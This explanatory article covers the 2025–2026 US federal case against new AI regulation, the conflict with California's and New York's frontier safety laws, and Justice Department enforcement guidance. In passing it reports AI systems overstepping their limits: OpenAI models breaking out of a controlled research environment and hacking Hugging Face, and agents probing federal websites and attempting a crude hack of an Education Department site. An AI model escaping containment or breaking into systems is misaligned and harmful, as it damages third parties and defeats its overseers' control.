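# The US Federal Case Against New AI Regulation, 2025–2026, and Its Conflict with State Safety Laws

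## Who can make rules for AI in the United States?

Since January 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump has argued that artificial intelligence needs little or no new regulation. It says that existing criminal, consumer, civil rights and liability laws already cover people who misuse AI, and that new rules would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Several states have chosen to regulate AI anyway. California and New York have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have proposed federal safety laws. The administration has responded with executive orders, court challenges and requests that Congress override the states.

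Much of this dispute is about who has the power to make rules for AI. The Constitution divides lawmaking between the federal government and the fifty states. Within the federal government, Congress writes the laws and the president carries them out. A president who dislikes a California law therefore cannot simply cancel it. Most of the moves since 2025 make sense only in light of that limit.

### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

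A statute is a law that a legislature passes. For a federal statute, both houses of Congress must approve the same text, and then either the president must sign it or two thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. States pass statutes in much the same way, with a governor in the president's place. A statute can bind private companies, and it normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

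Congress often leaves agencies to fill in the details of a statute. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes using power that a statute gives it. For example, Congress requires medical devices to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out what a manufacturer must prove before selling one. Companies must obey regulations just as they must obey statutes. Before issuing a regulation, an agency must usually publish a draft, take public comments and explain its final choice, a process that can take a year or more. A court can strike down a regulation that goes further than the statute allows.

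An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Order*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of American politics Ballotpedia, defines such orders as directing officials within the executive branch to take or stop some action on policy or management. A president can sign one quickly and without a vote, and the next president can undo it just as quickly. The order binds the agencies, but to reach a private company or a state, the president must use a power that the Constitution or a statute already grants, or tell an agency to use one.

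### When federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When a valid federal law and a state law conflict, judges must apply the federal one. Lawyers call this preemption.

How much state law gives way to federal law depends largely on what Congress wrote. In 1990, for example, Congress passed a food labelling statute that bars states from requiring a Nutrition Facts panel different from the one the FDA sets by regulation. But Congress left states free to require warnings about food safety, so a cereal box sold in California may carry a chemical warning that the same box in Nevada lacks.

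Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a federal statute or a regulation authorized by one. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. When Congress has not said what it meant to displace, courts apply further tests, but they still start from a federal law.

There is little federal law on AI because Congress has never passed a general AI statute. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, coordinates federal research and legally defines AI, but it puts no safety duties on developers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 does bind companies, but only on a narrow subject. It prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them.

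Binding rules therefore come from other sources, including sector regulators working under older statutes. The FDA reviews AI software that reads medical images, and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, began a campaign against companies that made deceptive claims about AI products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to require licenses for certain frontier models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers.

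Other rules come from general laws that don't mention AI. An employer who turns away applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a computer program screened them. By contrast, the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 is voluntary guidance unless a law or contract requires a company to follow it.

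States also regulate AI. California, Colorado and New York have AI statutes, and so do Texas and Utah, where Republican governors signed them, so the division over state regulation does not run neatly along party lines. Cities can make rules too. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit.

### From Executive Order 14110 to Executive Order 14179

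For a little over a year, the federal government imposed a duty specifically on frontier developers. President Joe Biden created it on October 30, 2023, when he signed an order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and consists mostly of instructions to agencies, such as appointing chief AI officers and writing security guidance, but one part applied directly to the companies.

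Under that part, a company that was training a sufficiently large model, or planning to, had to report to the federal government on several matters:

- its training activities, and how it protected them from theft and sabotage;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with a copy and enough computing power run it), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what dangerous things it can be made to do.

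The order initially set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, more than any model then on the market was known to have used. It set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, out of concern about biological weapons.

Biden needed statutory authority to require this reporting. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense, including the power to obtain information. The duty was fairly light, since developers had to tell the government what they were doing but didn't need a license to train a model or approval to release one. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

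That left the duty easy to remove. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other actions. Fox News said the Biden order had made technology companies keep the government informed about their most powerful systems before release, and quoted a White House fact sheet that called it "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". The change required neither a vote in Congress nor an agency comment period. If the reporting duty had been in a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

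Three days later, on January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The text in the Federal Register (2025) declares a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The practical instructions all went to officials:

- The president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had 180 days to produce an action plan.
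- Agencies had to go through what they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.
- The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

The new order contained no replacement for the reports on training runs and safety tests. The public submitted more than 10,000 comments on the action plan, and Trump announced the finished 28-page document on July 23, 2025. According to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025), the plan set out how the United States would lead in AI development, manufacturing and diplomacy.

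The federal withdrawal only partly explains why states began regulating AI. California's legislature passed a frontier safety bill in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, and drew heavily on that order in writing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed a different one, SB 53, in September 2025. By the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the revocation of Biden's order had ended the federal reporting duty that such state laws would have supplemented.

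Since then, Trump has used only executive orders. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with private companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

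### Why federal documents now refer to "Super Intelligence"

Recent federal documents use a different name for AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had tried out the name at the United Nations the week before and then polled his followers on social media. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior" intelligence. The leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary Accord with the president the same day as the order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treated the two as separate documents.

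"Super Intelligence" in the order covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" did. The order uses the definition already in federal law, at section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, which is roughly any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set for it. That definition covers a bank's credit-scoring program as well as a frontier model. It differs greatly from what AI researchers mean by "superintelligence", which Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* as a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A federal notice about Super Intelligence in hiring is therefore about AI in hiring, and implies nothing about whether machines have surpassed people.

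The executive order leaves the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, the law firm Wiley (2026) told its clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can amend the current one because it is in a statute. On December 6, 2026, Giella still gave the old definition as the one that applies.

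The renaming shows how far an executive order reaches, on a subject where little is at stake. Federal agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects listed had "AI" in their descriptions. The order has no force outside the executive branch. Newsom signed his own order the next day telling California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term for AI in general. For companies, the renaming is more a nuisance than a legal change. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, advised them to prepare for two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others.

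Two bodies now use the new name and are easy to confuse. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported in October that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Super Intelligence Task Force, formed in November, is a Justice Department unit that coordinates enforcement of existing law in cases involving AI.

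### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's Executive Order 14110.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill.
- July 23, 2025: Trump announces the AI Action Plan.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier safety law.
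- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the December 2025 order against state AI laws.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- March 20, 2026: The White House sends Congress its recommendations for a national AI law.
- May 14, 2026: Colorado repeals its 2024 AI Act and replaces it with a narrower law.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI security.
- September 29, 2026: Trump signs the renaming order, and he and AI company leaders sign the Accord.
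- Early December 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders calls on Congress to pause advanced AI.

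## Why does the administration say new AI rules would do harm?

Trump and his officials have made their case against new AI rules mainly in Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech of February 2025, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and in Trump's own posts and remarks. The case combines four arguments, which depend on different facts:

- New rules would slow American developers down, and China would then win the race to build AI.
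- They would discourage the investment that drives economic growth.
- They would protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors.
- State laws would force political ideology into AI models.

In September 2026 Trump added a fifth argument, that a capable president makes further rules unnecessary.

### What Vance and Trump have said

On February 11, 2025, Vance addressed the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies in Paris. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration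 would steer the technology toward creating jobs. The Washington Times (2025) also quoted him as saying that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". He did allow that some safety concerns remained.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) turned the speech into recommendations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed its introduction with David Sacks, then the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, then the acting national security adviser. The plan compared AI to the space race and called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. It recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and limit AI funding for states whose rules might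 make the money less effective.

The plan is more moderate than its slogans. It says the federal government should not stop states from passing "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", though it names no law that meets this description. It also calls for the government to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The plan is not formally binding (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025), so agencies still had to act to put it into effect.

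In a November 2025 post that Fox News reported, Trump wrote that state overregulation threatened a "Major Growth Engine" and demanded "one Federal Standard". In December he posted that the country needed a single rulebook to stay ahead and that companies could not be expected to get fifty approvals. A federal standard is still regulation, so in these posts Trump objected more to states writing the rules than to having rules.

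Trump's position hardened in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI companies should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. A reporter asked Trump about their call the next day. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he acknowledged that some regulation was needed and said "We can put guardrails", but gave no specifics. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

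A day later Trump seemed to take the concession back. He wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Chitwood, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, 2026). He also claimed that the industry was already regulated (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). In another post he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and likened fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

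The administration makes a better case in the speech and the plan than in these posts. There it argues that AI carries some risks, but that rules written too early would do more damage than they prevent.

### Would new rules let China win?

Vance gave a security reason for caring which country leads in AI. He accused hostile foreign governments of using AI to censor speech, spread propaganda and strengthen military intelligence, and promised to block such efforts (The Daily Signal, 2025). Few American politicians of either party would want China to lead, but that doesn't settle whether the United States should have fewer safety rules.

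Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined what else would have to be true. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and finds three premises behind it:

1. A lead gained by moving faster lasts long enough to matter.
2. Regulation slows developers down substantially.
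3. A country is safer if it gets further ahead without safeguards than if it keeps the safeguards and gives up some speed.

On the first premise, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. AI is software, and knowledge of how to build it spreads quickly. Those measurements end in early 2025, but the situation at the end of 2026 is similar. American companies still have the strongest models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

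A short lead can support either side. Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to trade lasting safety for an advantage that disappears in months. The administration could answer that a rule that delays development by a few months would erase a lead of only a few months. This reply is fair if a brief lead matters a great deal, for example because the first country to build a very capable system could use it to pull further ahead. The reply is much weaker if other countries catch up the following year.

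The Action Plan ties victory in AI to scale, saying that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The size of an ecosystem depends on chips, electricity and how many countries build on American technology, as well as on who releases the best model. The American lead is larger in chips than in models, and the government protects it with export controls. The plan calls for enforcing those controls more strictly and closing loopholes in them. The administration therefore already accepts that some regulation can help the United States stay ahead, and a safety law that doesn't affect the supply of chips would not reduce the American lead in them.

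The administration offers the least evidence for its second premise, about how much regulation slows developers. Neither Vance's speech nor the Action Plan quantifies the delay. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation. One review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Research on limiting factory emissions is not a very good guide to how testing requirements would affect AI companies.

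The Action Plan says that the main bottleneck for AI is often slow adoption, especially in large organizations, rather than the supply of models. It blames distrust of the technology, a complex regulatory landscape, and "a lack of clear governance and ...". A hospital, for example, may hesitate to buy an AI system because of the rules it would have to follow, or because there is no accepted way to tell whether the system is safe. On the plan's account, removing rules would speed up some uses of AI, and adding standards would speed up others.

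How much a rule slows a frontier developer also depends on the kind of rule. If a company needs an agency's approval to release a model, it has to wait until the agency decides. SB 53 instead mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which they can do while keeping their own release schedules. This takes staff time, though leading developers were already publishing safety plans before the law required it. The administration has not yet shown that such disclosure duties cause a measurable delay.

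A safety failure, by contrast, did slow one developer in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. The administration could reply that OpenAI stopped without a legal requirement, because companies have their own reasons to fix dangerous systems. But OpenAI stopped after its models had attacked another company. Accidents also delay development, so a fair estimate of how safety rules affect its speed would have to include the delays they prevent.

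On the third premise, Abiri argues that deregulation would leave the United States more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, and to biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, competing countries could deploy systems that nobody controls. AI capabilities spread, so an adversary may soon obtain a dangerous capability that an American company builds without safeguards.

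That is a serious objection to racing without any precautions, but Abiri overstates it by writing that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of uncontrollable systems, which the paper gives no way to establish. The objection also applies only partly to the Action Plan, which recommends government evaluations of frontier models, investment in biosecurity and research on controlling AI. The administration and its critics agree on more of these precautions than their slogans imply, and mainly disagree about whether the law should require companies to take them.

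The administration's position may also hurt the United States diplomatically. Gregory Allen, who studies AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Shivaram (2025) that overregulation was a reasonable worry, but he thought abandoning safety altogether could give China a chance to lead on it. If other countries choose their suppliers partly on trust, Chinese leadership on safety would put the United States at a disadvantage in the contest for the largest AI ecosystem.

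Overall, the race argument has some force against rules that would make developers wait for permission. It has much less against disclosure.

### Would regulation hurt economic growth?

The growth argument assumes that AI spending is large enough to matter to the economy and that regulation reduces it. The first assumption is plausible. Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States, and credited the country's "open regulatory environment".

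Supporters of the administration usually point to Europe as evidence that regulation does harm. The Free Press praised Vance's speech and contrasted the United States with Europe, which it described as a leader in AI regulation without an AI industry. Vance complained in particular about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. He said it forced small firms to pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some had blocked European users.

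Compliance costs usually burden small firms more than large ones. But comparing Europe with the United States can't show how much of the gap comes from AI rules, because the two differ in many other ways. Vance mentioned one in the same speech, when he said that too many allied countries were driving reliable power off their grids just as AI companies needed more of it. Europe also has some successful AI companies, such as the Swedish startup Lovable, whose valuation Kahn gives as $13.3 billion.

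California offers a closer test, because SB 53 has applied there since January 2026. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, has to comply with it. By August the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarizes. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in a May funding round.

Anthropic's success shows that a frontier developer can attract enormous investment while a state safety law applies to it, though the company might have grown even faster without the law. The administration's best answer is that Trump was warning about laws in fifty states, and that California's law is lighter than others might be. The section "How much does it cost to have different rules in different states?" covers the cost of complying with many different laws. The administration could also argue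 that the worst losses are the startups that nobody founds because of regulation. That could be true, but it is hard to check, and the same argument could be made against almost any regulation.

Growth also doesn't account for all the harm a rule might prevent. A rule that slightly reduced investment but prevented a very costly accident could still leave the country better off. To show otherwise, the administration would need to estimate the harms as well as the investment.

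### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Vance questioned the motives of those calling for regulation. In a speech clip on Dailymotion, he said that those demanding it most aggressively are very often companies already established in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. In the same speech, he promised that the administration would not "snuff out the startups and the grad students".

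As in other industries, a large company can afford lawyers, testers and lobbyists, and a small one often can't. A rule that costs each of them $10 million may put the small company out of business while hardly affecting the large one. The argument therefore holds for AI only if the proposed rules would apply to small firms or to firms trying to become large, and if the cost would be high enough to keep them out of the market.

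In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks again accused Amodei of pursuing regulatory capture, by which he meant using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The dispute began on the podcast Sacks co-hosts, where the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called Baker's claim "complete and utter nonsense".

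In a reply on X recounted by Kahn, Amodei wrote that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He thought it was too simple to see all regulation as slow and open to capture, as Silicon Valley libertarians tend to, or as a check on corporate power, as other people do. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models.

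Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office that issues driving licenses and is notorious for long lines. He predicted that the agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He also accused Amodei of wanting to keep frontier AI in a few hands, and argued that it was too powerful to centralize.

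The thresholds in existing laws mostly support Amodei's argument. SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in August was about 130 times that amount. The law doesn't cover startups that build products on somebody else's model, and it places lighter duties on small companies that train a model above the computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act also targets the largest developers, and neither law threatens graduate students.

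Sacks could still reply that thresholds set for large companies may eventually cover smaller ones. Computing gets cheaper, so in a few years a startup may be able to afford a training run that only the richest companies can afford today. Legislators can also lower a threshold, or add duties once an agency exists to enforce them. Even rules that apply only to large firms can favor incumbents by making it harder for a growing company to join them. These are good reasons to update thresholds and be wary of licensing, but they don't show that today's disclosure laws keep competitors out.

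Sacks's prediction of queues also applies only to a system of approvals, since a company that only has to publish a document doesn't have to wait for permission. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content, so Chinese companies don't work free of regulation. But labeling rules probably do little to slow the training of frontier models, so Sacks may be right that China would not copy an American approval system.

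Kahn also defends the DMV itself. Most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He grants that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that an industry can have both safety regulation and plenty of competition. It is less relevant to frontier AI, where the cost of computing already limits the field to a few companies.

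Vance and Trump have described the effect of regulation on AI companies differently. Vance said companies were asking for regulation because it would help them. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump wondered why they would ask for it, since he thought it could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule is unlikely to both help large companies and ruin them, though light rules might do the first and heavy rules the second.

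Critics within Trump's party have used the incumbent argument to oppose overriding state AI laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote in November 2025 that overriding them would be a "subsidy to Big Tech", according to Fox News. If large companies gain from having no state rules, their lobbying against those rules deserves the same suspicion that Vance wanted for their lobbying in favor of rules.

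### Do state laws force ideology into AI models?

In the November 2025 post, Trump wrote that some states were trying to embed "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in AI models, and that this produced "Woke AI". His example was "Black George Washington". He was alluding to February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced historically false images, including Black Founding Fathers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people.

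The episode did happen, but no state law caused it. Google had tuned the system to show a variety of people and had done it badly. The administration's main example of a state law that imposes ideology is Colorado's AI Act, which the state did not pass until May 2024. That law covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not the pictures a chatbot draws.

Trump's December 2025 order makes a stronger version of the argument, saying that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". Suppose a bank's model accurately predicts who will repay a loan, but its predictions lead to more refusals in one racial group than in another. If the law treats that difference as discrimination, the bank may have to change the model's outputs, which may make them less accurate. Designers of such systems do face this trade-off. The political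 disagreement over whether avoiding unequal results is ideology or civil rights protection predates AI.

Even if the administration is right about Colorado, its argument doesn't apply to the frontier safety laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks and don't require a model's outputs to express a view on race, sex or politics. Colorado has since narrowed its law.

The administration has also tried to influence what models say. The Action Plan recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary risk framework. The administration can answer that a customer may choose what to buy, and this does differ from a legal duty because companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. Still,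 someone in government has to decide which models count as objective. DeSantis had the opposite worry, that without state laws Florida could not protect residents from online censorship of political speech.

### Is a "SMART PRESIDENT" enough?

In September 2026, Trump argued for relying on his administration's discretion. He wrote that it had already stopped AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. His argument is reasonable on speed, since Congress can take years to pass a statute and AI models change within months. A president who can act the same week may deal with a new danger better than a rule written for older models.

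This works only if the president learns of the danger in time. The reporting duty in Biden's order is gone, though officials can still ask companies for information and companies can volunteer it. A president who relies on judgment needs more information than one who relies on fixed rules, but Trump's policy legally guarantees less of it than Biden's order did.

Relying on the president's discretion also works only while the right person holds the office. The next president would inherit the same discretion, and may be less capable or disagree with Trump about which AI projects are dangerous. Companies would have to guess what the White House will tolerate, which is the kind of uncertainty the administration says it wants to remove. And a president can use only the powers that existing law provides, so the claim that no new rules are needed depends on how far those powers go.

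## Are existing enforcement powers enough to deal with AI?

The administration's central claim is that the United States already has the laws it needs. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the email. This argument is strongest when somebody uses AI to commit an existing offense. It is much weaker when an AI system does damage that nobody intended, and weaker still when a company has built a dangerous model but has not yet released it.

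### Blanche's case against new laws

Attorney General Todd Blanche repeatedly made the argument in September 2026, as reports accumulated of AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own, such as browsing websites or running code.) On September 15 he told reporters at the White House that "there's a lot of criminal laws" and that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke them, according to Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026). "We're prosecutors, not regulators," he said. He also said the department had already charged people in many cases involving AI, according to *ABD Adalet Bakanlığı, yapay zekayla bağlantılı suçları soruşturacağını açıkladı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

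Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several federal websites in unexpected ways. The company said the agents had read only public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found a more serious incident, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried a crude hack of a Department of Education website and failed.

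Blanche responded that prosecutors already had the tools to deal with bad actors (Bacall, 2026, *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*). He said of new AI laws, "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

Many state enforcers disagree that existing powers are enough. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Because these officials enforce existing consumer law, their view of its limits deserves some weight, although enforcers usually favor having more laws to enforce.

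In November the Justice Department set up its Super Intelligence Task Force. The unit handles criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The unit is separate from the AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state AI laws. A task force can put more lawyers on AI cases and help them share what they learn, but it can't create new crimes.

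### What the December 2026 guidance asks of companies

On December 3, Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memo on compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. These programs are the internal rules, training and checks that a company uses to keep its staff within the law. Prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, so the memo matters mostly once they suspect a crime.

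In the Department of Justice's announcement (2026), Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the guidance would encourage companies to adopt AI safely and give them "predictability". The memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular technology, test or record-keeping method. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

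Under the memo, using "SI", the government's new name for AI, "does not change the elements of an offense", which are the facts that prosecutors must prove to convict. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* that a company can't escape criminal law by handing a task to an AI system, but that unexpected behavior by the system does not by itself create criminal liability. Somebody responsible must have taken part in the crime with the mental state that the offense requires. That usually means acting knowingly, though for some offenses willful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth) is enough.

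Poor controls don't prove that mental state under most statutes. The memo notes a few exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to maintain programs against money laundering. Congress decided that a bank's failure to guard against crime could be an offense in itself. It has passed no such law for AI developers, so a developer can have very poor safeguards without committing a federal crime.

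Companies under investigation should expect prosecutors to ask:

- what the company authorized the AI to do, and who was responsible for overseeing it;
- how the company tracks risks, and how managers hear about incidents and respond to them;
- whether its controls were a reasonable response to the risks of the work it handed over;
- whether its records give a reliable account of what people instructed, decided and warned about, and of what the system did;
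- whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside suppliers.

The questions about records are the most demanding. Many businesses buy AI services with "zero data retention", meaning the provider doesn't store the prompts or answers. They often do so to protect confidential information. Blanche's memo says prosecutors should examine whether that choice was reasonable, given the risks of the work and whatever other evidence the company kept. Robinson notes that it isn't yet clear how prosecutors will treat companies that deleted data to comply with privacy laws.

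A company earns credit for a program that gives AI risks appropriate attention and resources, "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". Finding a problem early enough to fix it, and reporting it to the government, counts strongly in the company's favor. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a program works.

The credit can be substantial. Under the department's self-disclosure policy, as revised in May 2025, a company that meets all the conditions can avoid prosecution, and one that narrowly misses them will usually get a non-prosecution agreement, according to the law firm Benesch. A company that thinks it may face prosecutors therefore has a good reason to keep logs and limit what its agents can do. That reason is much weaker for companies that consider prosecution unlikely, and the memo's statement about unplanned behavior makes prosecution for accidents unlikely.

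The approach is also less new than the name "Super Intelligence" suggests. The Criminal Division had already added AI to its compliance guidance in September 2024, under Biden (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024, *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update*). The new memo supplements that guidance with more detail on agents and records.

The effect of guidance like this depends on whom prosecutors choose to investigate. Andrew Weissmann, a former federal prosecutor, complained the day after the memo that the department was plainly not applying it to the chipmaker Nvidia, which he said had never had a chief compliance officer. Blanche has said he has no reason to doubt that Nvidia is a good corporate citizen. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because prosecutors rarely have to explain why they didn't pursue a company.

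### What each existing power requires

Criminal law is only part of the argument that existing law is enough to deal with AI. Federal agencies, state officials and injured people can also bring civil cases, which often don't require proof of intent.

| Power | Who can use it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud | Federal prosecutors | A scheme to obtain money or property through important falsehoods, with intent to defraud |
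| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal prosecutors, and some victims | In most cases, intentional access to a computer without authorization, or intentional damage to one |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | Deception: a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something that matters to their choices. Unfairness: substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh |
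| Civil rights law | Federal agencies and the people affected | Worse treatment because of race, sex, age or another protected trait or, under some statutes, an unjustified practice with unequal effects |
| Product liability | Injured people | A defective product that caused injury or property damage |
| Negligence | Injured people | A duty to take care, a failure to take it, and damage that resulted |
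| State consumer protection law | State attorneys general, and often consumers | Usually an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce |

Fraud law adapts easily to AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. An AI statute would not have made that case easier. Some of the Department of Justice's other AI cases concern hardware. In March 2026 it announced charges under export control law against three people accused of conspiring to send servers containing American AI technology to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

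The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking, and it also lets some victims sue. Amazon used it in November 2025 to sue the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity had designed the agent to do that, so the dispute was over whether the customers' permission was enough. The law is harder to apply when an agent breaks in unexpectedly.

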